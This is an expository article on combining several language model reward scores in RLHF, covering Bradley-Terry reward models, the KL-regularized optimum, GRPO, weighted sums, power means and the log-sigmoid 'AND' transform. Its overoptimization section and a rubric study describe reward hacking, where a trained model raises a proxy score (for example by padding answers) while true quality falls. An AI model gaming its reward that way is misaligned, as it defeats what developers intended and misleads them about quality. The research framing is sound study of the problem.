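# Concave, logarithmic and multiplicative ways of combining language model rewards

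## How language model rewards are combined and optimized

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to make its answers more useful and less likely to do harm. Much of this training is reinforcement learning. The model writes a response to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the response a number called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. When the scores come from a model of people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

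Developers usually want an assistant to be helpful, harmless and factually accurate, and many score each of these criteria separately. The optimizer uses a single number, so a function called an aggregation rule combines the scores into one. The choice of rule determines whether a high score on one criterion can make up for a failure on another. The usual rule is a weighted sum. Logarithmic, concave and multiplicative rules are meant to favor responses that are adequate on every criterion. How well they succeed depends a good deal on where the scores come from and how the optimizer uses them.

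### Reward models and their missing zero

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. Its training data are comparisons: an annotator, human or AI, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the standard way to get from such choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the chance that one item beats another to its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e to the power of a score r gives

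p(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the two responses, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 between the scores means even odds, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance that annotators prefer the first response. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all the annotators' choices. A pair that the model ranks correctly by a gap of 2 has a loss of 0.13, compared with 2.13 for a pair it ranks incorrectly by the same gap.

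The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. As Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, one can therefore add any amount C(x) to all the scores for a prompt, and a different amount for another prompt, without changing the fit. A score of 4 may belong to an excellent response on one prompt and a poor one on another. A harmlessness score of 1.5 also isn't equivalent to a helpfulness score of 1.5, because the two reward models' scores can be shifted independently. Subtracting the score of a chosen reference response to the same prompt gives a meaningful quantity, the log-odds that annotators prefer the response to the reference.

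### The KL-regularized objective and its solution

Training on the reward alone would let the model drift anywhere the scores are high. Developers therefore usually charge it for moving away from its starting point, the base model. Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the base model gives response y to prompt x, π(y|x) for the same probability under the model in training, and u(x, y) for whatever number training maximizes, which may be a raw reward or some function of several rewards. For each prompt, the objective is to maximize

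E[u(x, y)] − γ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The expectation E is taken over responses generated by the trained model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over those responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant γ sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from π₀. Lambert describes this KL penalty as the most popular way of restraining RLHF as of 2026.

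The problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/γ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/γ) over all responses y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. If q denotes the distribution on the right-hand side, the objective equals γ · log Z(x) − γ · KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = q, so π = q is the unique maximizer.

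For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the base model usually gives the worst one.

| Response | Base probability | u | Trained, γ = 1 | Trained, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Adequate | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Thorough | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With γ = 1, the three weights are 0.60 × 1, 0.30 × 2.72 and 0.10 × 7.39. They sum to 2.15, and dividing each weight by that sum gives the fourth column. Halving γ to 0.5 doubles every exponent, which gives the thorough response most of the probability. The average of u rises from 0.5 in the base model to 1.06 at γ = 1 and 1.59 at γ = 0.5, while the KL divergence rises from 0 to about 0.30 and then to 1.06.

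For any two responses to a prompt, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(Δu/γ), where Δu is the difference between their values of u. Adding the same constant to u for every response does not change Δu, so the free shift C(x) does not affect the trained probabilities as long as u is the raw score or a weighted sum of raw scores.

### Best-of-k, PPO and GRPO

The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-k, which requires no training. It draws k responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. Like training, this shifts the distribution of outputs, by a KL divergence of log k − (k − 1)/k. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used this formula to put best-of-k and reinforcement learning on the same scale. The divergence grows slowly with k, from 1.8 at k = 16 to 5.9 at k = 1,000.

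Training changes the model's weights. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the main reinforcement learning algorithms for language models back to one goal, maximizing expected reward. The classic algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. The advantage of a token (a word or piece of a word) measures how far the outcome is above or below that prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It stops adjusting a token's probability once an update has moved it past a set margin in the desired direction.

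The critic is typically about as large as the language model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't use a critic. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that paper), scores them all, subtracts the group's mean score from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the result as its advantage. For example, if four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The third response's score equals the group's mean, so its advantage does not push its probability up or down.

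Vojnovic and Yun (2025) note in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that shifting all the scores in a group, or scaling them by a positive factor, doesn't change these advantages. In groups of two, the advantages depend only on which response scores higher, not by how much. They also derive the distribution that GRPO converges to, which differs from the exponential formula above. That formula is exact for the standard KL-regularized objective, which PPO approximates. For GRPO, it gives the direction of change but not exact probabilities.

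### The weighted sum and compensation

With n criteria, the weighted sum is u = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ, where each score rᵢ has a fixed weight wᵢ. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) calls this linear scalarization and describes it as the way multi-objective RLHF merges several reward models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as the simplest option for a chat model but warns that helpfulness can outweigh safety.

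Suppose someone asks how to clear a blocked drain. One response recommends trying a plunger, then calling a plumber. Another is far more detailed, but one of its steps is to pour bleach on top of an acid cleaner, which releases chlorine gas. Each score is the difference from an ordinary reference answer's score, so 0 means "as good as the reference".

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum |
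|---|---|---|---|
| Plunger, then plumber | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Detailed, with bleach and acid | 5 | −3 | 2 |

A harmlessness score of −3 means that annotators would prefer the reference on safety about 95 times in 100. With equal weights, the two responses still have the same total score, so by the exponential formula training leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the base model. If the dangerous answer were slightly more polished, raising its other score to 5.5, training would increase its odds relative to the safe one by a factor of 1.65 at γ = 1. The high score on one criterion compensates for the low score on the other. Wang and colleagues give an example using win rates. A response that beats its reference 90% of the time on both criteria has the same total score as one that does so 45% of the time on one criterion and 99% on the other.

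Raising the weight on harmlessness helps only up to a point. At a weight of 2, the safe answer has a total of 3 and the dangerous one −1, but a dangerous answer with a helpfulness score of 9 would tie with the safe one. With any finite weight, a high enough score on one criterion can still make up for a low score on another. Weights can also be hard to set. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains models that handle text and images with a weighted sum of four terms, for safety, helpfulness, efficiency and (with a minus sign) refusals of innocent requests. When early experiments gave safety and over-refusal about equal weight, the model swung between refusing too much and complying unsafely, so the final version weights safety much more heavily. Gains on some terms can also make up for losses in correctness. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent for which a linear sum improved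 the easier terms while the share of exactly correct answers fell.

### Why a transform that keeps the ranking still matters

Replacing every reward with its square root, or with any other function that always increases, preserves the ranking of responses but can change which model has the higher average reward. Training maximizes this average, which depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. For example, suppose one model's responses all have a reward of 2, while another's have a reward of 0 half the time and 5 the other half. The second model has the higher average, 2.5 against 2, but after taking square roots the first does, 1.41 against 1.12.

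The exponential formula shows the effect directly because it depends on differences in u. Wang and colleagues consider two responses that beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time, a difference few readers would notice. With raw Bradley-Terry scores and γ = 1, training multiplies the odds in favor of the second response by 10. With the log-sigmoid transform, which sets u to the logarithm of the win rate, the factor is 1.01. Taking logarithms also changes the advantages in GRPO. For the scores 1, 2, 3 and 6 from the earlier group, the advantages become −1.38, −0.31, 0.31 and 1.38. Training now pushes the best response up less and the worst response down more, and the response that scored 3 has a small positive advantage instead of zero.

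Best-of-k and GRPO with groups of two depend only on how the responses rank, so transforming the combined reward changes nothing for either. Transforming each criterion's score before adding, however, can change the ranking. In the drain example, capping each score at 1 before adding leaves the safe answer's total at 2 but lowers the dangerous answer's total to −2.

The Bradley-Terry scores for a prompt can all be shifted by the same constant, and this now causes a problem. If the harmlessness model's scores for this prompt were all 10 points higher, they would fit the annotators' choices just as well, but both answers would reach the cap on both criteria and the dangerous one would tie with the other. A nonlinear transform therefore has a definite meaning only once someone fixes the zero, usually by choosing a reference score for each prompt.

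### Overoptimization

Reward models are imperfect, and optimizing hard against one can bring out its errors. Gao and colleagues made the standard measurement of this effect in 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, using best-of-k or PPO, and measured the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept improving. This pattern, in which the measured score rises while true quality stalls or declines, is called overoptimization or reward hacking. For best-of-k, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the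 proxy, so it peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty acted much like early stopping and did not improve the gold score available at a given KL divergence, though the researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Lambert separates overoptimization from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized model gets better at earning the proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy doesn't fully match the intended goal.

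Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and studied how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their analysis, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. More data therefore increases the safety margin slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the square root of log M by only about 40%. A developer who combines several reward models optimizes against all of them under a single KL limit, however little data the weakest was trained on.

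## What it means to be adequate on every criterion

Developers who give up the weighted sum usually want something closer to a logical AND, where an answer should be helpful, harmless and correct. But AND combines statements that are true or false, and reward models output scores. With scores, "good on every criterion" can have at least five meanings, and which of two answers is better sometimes depends on the meaning chosen.

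Suppose a developer scores answers from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and harmlessness, and considers 0.6 the lowest acceptable score on either. Answer P scores 0.65 on both. Answer Q scores 0.95 on helpfulness but 0.50 on harmlessness, which is below the threshold.

| Meaning | Quantity compared | P (0.65, 0.65) | Q (0.95, 0.50) | Better output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Are both scores at least 0.6? | Yes | No | P |
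| Lowest score | Minimum | 0.65 | 0.50 | P |
| Joint probability | Chance that both criteria hold | 0.30 to 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.50 | Depends |
| Balance | Gap between the scores | 0 | 0.45 | P |
| Diminishing returns | Sum of square roots | 1.61 | 1.68 | Q |

The threshold rule is the most literal version of AND. It sets a threshold tᵢ for each criterion and accepts an output only if sᵢ ≥ tᵢ for every i. Because the result is only pass or fail, with thresholds of 0.60 the rule treats (0.60, 0.60) and (0.95, 0.95) alike, and a harmlessness score of 0.59 is as bad as one of 0.05. This makes the rule a poor training signal for a model that fails most of the time. If every response in a GRPO group fails, they all get the same reward, and the group gives the model no information about how to improve.

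Maximizing the lowest score gives a finer ranking. When all criteria share a threshold, every output that passes still ranks above every output that fails, because a passing output's lowest score is at least the threshold and a failing output's is below it. When the thresholds differ, ranking by the smallest value of sᵢ − tᵢ does the same. But only the lowest score counts, so (0.65, 0.65) ranks above (0.64, 0.99), although both pass and most people would choose the latter.

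Sometimes a score is a probability, such as the chance that an annotator would find the answer acceptable on that criterion. A developer may then want to maximize the chance that the answer is acceptable on all criteria. For two criteria with separate probabilities a and b, this joint probability can be anywhere from a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of a and b, depending on how often the two failures coincide. If the criteria are independent, the probabilities multiply, and Q has the higher joint probability, 0.475 against 0.42. A developer who reads the scores as independent probabilities therefore has good reason to choose Q, even though the same scores would be good reason to reject it if read as measured levels of quality.

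An output is balanced if its scores are close to one another, whether or not they are adequate. An output with scores of (0.30, 0.30) is perfectly balanced but fails both thresholds, while one with (0.95, 0.70) is unbalanced but passes both. Economists use a weaker version of balance, the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, which counts a shift from a higher score to a lower one as an improvement if the total stays the same and the gap narrows.

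Diminishing returns means only that each further point on a criterion is worth less than the one before. Adding up any concave function of the scores, such as the square root, has this effect. Making up for a low score on one criterion then takes more points on the others, but it is still possible, and Q still wins in the example.

The difference between thresholds and diminishing returns also matters in psychological research on judgment. In 1970 Hillel Einhorn proposed a "conjunctive model", meant to represent people who apply a cut-off to each piece of information. Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, tested it on people who rated 40 job applicants from six numerical scores. Ogilvie fitted the model by taking logarithms of the scores and the ratings, and found that an ordinary linear model generally fitted better. The logarithmic version fitted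 about as well in a few conditions, including one in which the instructions stressed the consequences of bad decisions. But because a sum of logarithms contains no cut-off, a good fit would have been evidence of diminishing returns, and a poor fit doesn't show that the raters had no cut-offs.

### The power-mean family

A single formula connects the average to the minimum. For positive scores s₁, …, sₙ and positive weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to one, the power mean with exponent p is

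M_p(s) = (w₁s₁^p + … + wₙsₙ^p)^(1/p).

This is the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. It approaches the weighted geometric mean, s₁^w₁ · … · sₙ^wₙ, as p approaches 0, and the minimum score as p goes to minus infinity. Reducing p lowers the value of any output with unequal scores but doesn't change the value of an output with equal scores, so output P stays at 0.65 while output Q falls from 0.725 to 0.50.

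The exponent also sets the exchange rate between criteria. Increasing sᵢ slightly raises M_p in proportion to wᵢsᵢ^(p−1). For small changes, the gain in helpfulness that makes up for losing one point of harmlessness is therefore

(w_harmlessness / w_helpfulness) · (s_helpfulness / s_harmlessness)^(1−p).

The ratio of Q's scores is 0.95/0.50 = 1.9, so with equal weights its exchange rate is 1.9^(1−p). To show how far helpfulness can compensate for low harmlessness, the last column of the table below gives the harmlessness score at which an output with perfect helpfulness ties with one that scores 0.6 on both criteria.

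| p | Value of P | Value of Q | Helpfulness needed per point of harmlessness lost, at Q | Harmlessness at which (1, s) ties with (0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 0.65 | 0.725 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.707 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| 0 (geometric) | 0.65 | 0.689 | 1.9 | 0.36 |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0.65 | 0.655 | 3.6 | 0.43 |
| −2 | 0.65 | 0.626 | 6.9 | 0.47 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.65 | 0.500 | No amount is enough | 0.60 |

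The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means all rank Q above P, even though Q fails a threshold. The order changes at about p = −1.16, and by p = −2 P is clearly ahead. But an exponent of −2 doesn't enforce the threshold in general. An output with scores of (0.61, 0.61) passes both thresholds, but its mean of 0.61 is below Q's 0.626. The same problem arises at every finite p, because the mean of (1, 0.6) is always above 0.6. Harmlessness can therefore drop slightly below the threshold and the output will still rank above (0.6, 0.6).

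If scores have no upper limit and p is between 0 and 1, including the geometric mean, a high enough helpfulness score can make up for any positive harmlessness score, however low. If p is negative and the n criteria are equally weighted, an output with one score below t · n^(1/p) cannot match an output that scores t on everything, no matter how high its other scores are. At p = −2 this floor is 0.71t for two criteria but only 0.32t for ten, so adding criteria weakens the protection that a given exponent provides.

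Welfare economists use power means to combine people's well-being into a single measure. Cousins (2024), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, traces them to axioms named after the economists Gérard Debreu and Terence Gorman. Any ranking that satisfies these axioms orders outcomes the same way as a sum of logarithms or of powers. A theorem in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) adds the transfer principle, which limits the exponent p to at most 1.

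Cousins also describes a condition that leads to the minimum: any small enough transfer from a better-off to a worse-off group must be an improvement, however much is lost in the transfer. This condition is demanding. Suppose a developer could revise Q by giving up a little helpfulness for some harmlessness. Under the geometric mean, the revision is worthwhile if the gain in harmlessness is at least 53% of the loss in helpfulness. At p = −2, 15% is enough, and under the minimum, any gain is enough. Someone who finds this last trade unreasonable has a reason to reject the minimum as a measure of overall quality, even if they want firm thresholds.

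Many choices do not require a very low exponent. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two groups' rewards for three options are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). The sums are equal, but both the geometric mean and the minimum select the compromise because each of the other options gives one group zero. *FACES* (2026), which concerns emotional-support conversations, compared rules on existing candidate responses with five scores each. Among the quarter that an equally weighted mean ranked highest, 2.4% were critical failures. The rate was zero for the geometric mean, for a gated rule and for the Tchebycheff rule, which ranks options by their largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. The 2.4% is only 11 responses, and the comparison did not train a model on each rule. Still, it suggests that the geometric mean can be strict enough when failures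 are severe and the alternatives are good. P and Q are a harder case because Q's failure is mild and its other score is very high.

### Units, zeros and negative scores

All these comparisons assume that a score of 0.65 on helpfulness is comparable to 0.65 on harmlessness. Multiplying every harmlessness score by 1.4, as a change of unit might, changes P to (0.65, 0.91) and Q to (0.95, 0.70). The minimum now ranks Q higher. The geometric mean's ranking stays the same, because the change multiplies every output's geometric mean by the same factor. But moving the zero point can change that ranking. Subtracting 0.4 from every harmlessness score makes P (0.65, 0.25) and Q (0.95, 0.10), and the geometric mean then ranks P higher, 0.40 against 0.31. A threshold rule gives the same results after either change, provided that its thresholds are adjusted in the same way as the scores.

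Raw reward model scores have no fixed zero and are often negative, and power means can be undefined for negative values. Xiong and Singh (2025) faced this problem in *Projection Optimization* when they applied power means to RLHF, as Zhong and colleagues had done earlier. In Xiong and Singh's framework, developers choose weights, an exponent p of at most 1 and a required level c. The goal is to bring the model's rewards into a target set, where the power mean M_p is at least c. With p = 1, M_p is the usual weighted sum. At p = −∞, the target set contains exactly the points where every reward is at least c. The method applies the power mean to the model's average reward on each criterion, minus a KL penalty, so it doesn't guarantee that any single output is adequate.

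Xiong and Singh tested the method on Llama 2 7B, an open-weight language model from Meta. They also trained a model directly on the p = 0.5 aggregate of each output's rewards, replacing negative rewards with zero. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, the directly trained model was 1.31 away from the target set, against 0.015 for their method. They suspect that the replacement left the optimizer without a gradient, since changing a reward from −3 to −1 makes no difference once both become zero. The comparison also somewhat favors their method, because their method minimizes distance from the target set. At p = −∞, the results were mixed. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the lower of the two average rewards was 0.03 with their method and −0.14 with an existing method, max-min RLHF. For harmlessness and humor, it was 1.10 with their method and 1.15 with max-min RLHF.

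### Additive separability

Products and geometric means look very different from sums, but they produce the same kind of ranking. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms,

log(s₁ · s₂ · … · sₙ) = log s₁ + log s₂ + … + log sₙ,

and taking a logarithm never changes which of two positive numbers is larger. A ranking is additively separable if some sum v₁(s₁) + … + vₙ(sₙ) reproduces it, where each function vᵢ depends on one score only. For positive scores, this includes weighted sums, products, sums of log-sigmoids and every power mean with a finite exponent.

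In *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959), Debreu worked out when such a sum exists. The main condition is coordinate independence, as Wakker calls it in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (1988). If two outputs have the same score on one criterion, changing that shared score to any other value in both must not change their order. Wakker shows that if at least three criteria matter, a complete, transitive and continuous ranking is additively separable exactly when it satisfies this condition. With only two criteria, the ranking must also satisfy the Thomsen condition, a consistency test on ties. If (a, t) ties with (b, s), and (b, v) ties with (c, t), then (a, v) must tie with (c, s).

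Decision analysis helps people choose between options with several attributes. The corresponding condition in that field is mutual preferential independence, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their 1976 textbook. It means that trade-offs within any subset of the attributes do not depend on the levels of the other attributes (*Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence*).

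This restricts what a reward can express. Suppose a developer scores medical answers on correctness, detail and brevity. When the answer is correct, the developer prefers more detail, even if the answer is somewhat less brief. When it is wrong, the developer prefers the shorter version, because extra detail makes a wrong answer more convincing. No weighted sum, product or finite power mean can represent both preferences, because the order of the long and short versions would have to change with the correctness score they share. For the same reason, none of these rules can give a clear warning more weight relative to fluency when correctness and harmlessness are both low. In a product, the exchange rate between two criteria depends only on their own scores and weights.

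The minimum violates coordinate independence. If harmlessness is 0.9, raising helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the minimum, but if harmlessness is 0.3, the same change has no effect. A rule that requires every threshold to be met also violates it, because passing one more test adds to the reward only when the output passes all the others. This requirement to pass them all makes the rule non-additive. A reward that counts how many thresholds an output passes is an ordinary sum, so passing one can compensate for failing another. In a product, the other factors stop mattering when one factor is exactly zero, but they still matter when it is 0.01.

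Separability concerns only the order of outputs, not the size of the differences between them. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, point out that taking the exponential of an additive score gives an equally valid multiplicative one if only the ranking matters. The two are no longer equivalent when the numbers must also represent strengths of preference or expected utilities. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) notes that some applied papers overlook this and justify an additive function by preferential independence without stating any assumption about strength of preference. The choice also affects training. With γ = 1, the odds of Q relative to P rise by 5% if the reward is the product of the scores and by 12% if it is the logarithm of that product. Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative utility applies to preferences over whole distributions of outputs,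 which require further assumptions.

Developers can also combine the two kinds of rule. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) does this for rubrics, checklists that an AI judge uses to score a response. Its method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for a medical answer into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol. Each group adds its weight to the reward only if the answer meets all the group's criteria. If the criteria are met independently, raising the chance of meeting one raises the expected reward in proportion to the chance of meeting the rest of its group. An answer can still make up for failing one group by passing another. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit.

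The researchers checked these incentives before any training by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra medical item without analyzing it raised the additive reward by 7.3 points, but lowered the reward by 0.3 points when they grouped the same criteria without rewording them. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by less than one point under either rule, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Grouping had therefore removed the incentive to pad answers but had not given the critical advice more weight. With ProRubric's rewritten groups and failure clauses, the deletion lowered the reward by 2.2 points.

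They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and had another AI model judge its answers against physician-written criteria held out of training. The score fell from 54.1 before training to 26.0 after training on the additive reward, and to 36.8 after training on ProRubric. Grouping the original criteria word for word recovered about a third of the loss. Giving the judge the whole checklist and asking for one overall score recovered nearly 40%, so much of the benefit may come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately, whether or not the criteria are combined with a strict AND.

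## The log-sigmoid transform as a logical AND

Wang and colleagues base their reward on one possible meaning of "good on every criterion", joint probability. Their log-sigmoid-centered (LSC) transform subtracts a reference score from a response's score on a criterion, applies the sigmoid and takes the logarithm. The reward is the sum of the transformed scores. They derive the formula from a training goal, the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective, a definition of "good" and an assumption of independence. If all of these hold, the reward equals the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every criterion.

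### Deriving the transform for one criterion

For a single criterion, let G be 1 if a person judges the response good and 0 otherwise. Even for a fixed response G is uncertain, because people disagree. The goal is a model that writes what the base model would write, conditional on the response being good. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x, G = 1) = π₀(y|x) · p(G = 1 | x, y) / p(G = 1 | x).

The denominator is the same for every response to a prompt. Conditioning therefore multiplies each response's base probability by its chance of being good and then rescales. If people would approve one response 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, the first gains a factor of two over the second. Wang and colleagues also want to control how strongly training favors good responses, so they raise the chance to a power:

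π_target(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · p(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/γ).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". This is ordinary conditioning at γ = 1, and at γ = 0.1 it amounts to conditioning on ten people independently judging the response good.

KL-regularized training has the optimum π₀(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/γ) / Z(x). This matches the target if exp(u) is the chance of being good, which gives

u(x, y) = log p(G = 1 | x, y).

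It remains to get that chance from a reward model. If annotators had labeled single responses as good or bad, a reward model trained on the labels would output the log-odds of "good", and u would be log σ(r). Preference data contain only comparisons, so Wang and colleagues call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that preference as σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref(x) is the reference response's score. Their Theorem 1 follows:

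u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

The difference c = r − r_ref is the centered score. At c = 0 the transformed score is log 0.5, or −0.69. It rises toward zero as c increases and falls without limit as c decreases.

### Adding criteria

With n criteria there is a separate variable Gᵢ for each, and the goal is to condition on all of them being 1. The reward must then be the logarithm of the joint probability. Separate reward models supply only the individual probabilities, which do not determine the joint one, so Wang and colleagues assume that the judgments are independent once the prompt and response are fixed. Independent probabilities multiply, and their logarithms add, which gives Theorem 2:

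u(x, y) = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ,ref(x)).

Wang and colleagues' pair of responses with equal raw sums shows the difference.

| Chance of being good on A and B | Sum of centered scores | Joint probability | Sum of log-sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| 0.45 and 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 | −0.81 |

At γ = 1, training on the transformed sum multiplies the odds in favor of the first response by 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8. A smaller γ, which means a weaker KL penalty, raises this factor to the power 1/γ. Wang and colleagues used values of γ from about 0.014 to 0.11 when they combined helpfulness and harmlessness this way, which would have multiplied the odds for the same pair by at least 280.

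The raw sums tie for a reason that also has a probabilistic reading. Each centered score is the log-odds of being good on one criterion. Under independence, their sum is the logarithm of

p(good on everything) / p(bad on everything).

This ratio is 0.81/0.01 = 81 for the first response and 0.4455/0.0055 = 81 for the second. The ratio leaves out mixed verdicts, which are good on one criterion and bad on the other. The second response gets a mixed verdict 55% of the time, against 18% for the first. The transformed sum is higher for the first response because it counts every mixed verdict as a failure.

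Adding logarithms is therefore not enough to produce an AND. *MIRO* (2025), which trains image generators on several rewards at once, makes the same independence assumption. For each reward, it subtracts the log-probability of the lowest level from that of the highest, then adds up these differences. The paper concludes that, because of this sum, the method strongly favors images that do well on all the rewards over images that excel on only one. But if each reward has just two levels, each difference is the log-odds, and the two responses in the table would tie.

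### Training as conditioning

The claim that KL-regularized training amounts to conditioning goes back to Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that without a KL penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences well. With the penalty, the optimum is a Bayesian update in which the base model is the prior and exp(u/γ) is the evidence. On this view, the choice of transform determines what the base model is conditioned on.

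Conditioning on a good verdict can still leave a dangerous answer common. In the drain-cleaning example, the safe answer has centered scores of (1, 1) and the dangerous one (5, −3), so their probabilities of being good on both criteria are 0.53 and 0.047. At γ = 1, training therefore multiplies the odds of the safe answer over the dangerous one by 11, whereas the raw sum leaves those odds unchanged. But if these were the only two answers and the base model gave the dangerous one nine times as often, the trained model would still give the dangerous answer 44% of the time. At γ = 0.1, it would almost never give that answer.

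The match between training and conditioning is also exact only at the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice a KL penalty often does little more than early stopping would. A model stopped early has not reached the distribution in the formula. GRPO and best-of-k do not produce that distribution either, though with best-of-k the theorem still justifies ranking responses by their joint probability. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't explain why the average reward in RLHF grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence.

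### Reference scores

The reference determines what counts as "good". For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues use variations of a canned reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, no canned reply is a sensible standard, so they use a high percentile of the scores of the base model's responses to the prompt, by default the 85th. To estimate it, they sample 64 responses per prompt, compute the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and train two models to predict these from a prompt. If the scores follow a bell curve, the predicted mean plus 0.7 standard deviations is about the 75th percentile.

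A percentile defines a good response relative to the base model. If the base model answers a medical question badly nine times in ten, its 85th percentile response is still a bad answer, but matching it counts for as much as matching an excellent answer to an easy question. A canned refusal may be a sound standard of harmlessness, but comparing a response with it doesn't show how harmful the response is when annotators prefer the refusal.

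A response that exactly equals the reference on one criterion has a 50% chance of being good on it, and one that equals the references on ten criteria has a 0.5¹⁰ chance of being good on all ten, about 1 in 1,000. The transformed sum changes smoothly as a response crosses the reference, so the reference does not act as a pass mark.

Using one constant reference for all prompts does not work, because each prompt's scores include an arbitrary shift C(x). Suppose the scores for one prompt run from 4 to 8 and those for another from −8 to −4, although the two sets of responses are equally good. With a constant reference of 0, moving from the worst to the best response raises the transformed score by 0.018 on the first prompt and by 3.98 on the second. Training would then reward the same improvement over 200 times as much on the second prompt, only because of the shift. Wang and colleagues found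 that a constant reference of 0 did worse than leaving the reward untransformed.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) addresses the same arbitrary shift when combining several reward models trained on the same property. The minimum or median of their scores is meaningless if each model has its own C(x). The paper adds a small penalty during reward model training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair toward zero. This gives the scores a common zero point, but that zero lies about midway between the scores of the two responses that annotators happened to compare, and this midpoint may not be a good standard for either criterion.

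References also largely replace weights. Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores without weights, because they see no clear way to interpret weighting them, and adjust the references instead. A criterion with a lower reference reaches the flat part of the curve sooner, so more of the training effort goes to the others. When an equally weighted raw sum was the best baseline, they used the base model's median score as the reference for both criteria. When the best baseline put a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile.

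References only partly replace weights, however. If a response is 3 points above both references, raising the helpfulness reference by one point makes a small gain in helpfulness worth 2.5 times as much as an equal gain in harmlessness. If the response is 5 points below both, the same change makes it worth only 1.004 times as much. References therefore act as weights among good responses but have almost no effect among very bad ones. An explicit weight works for both, and it has a loose interpretation. Giving harmlessness a weight of 2 squares its probability, as if two people independently had to find the response harmless.

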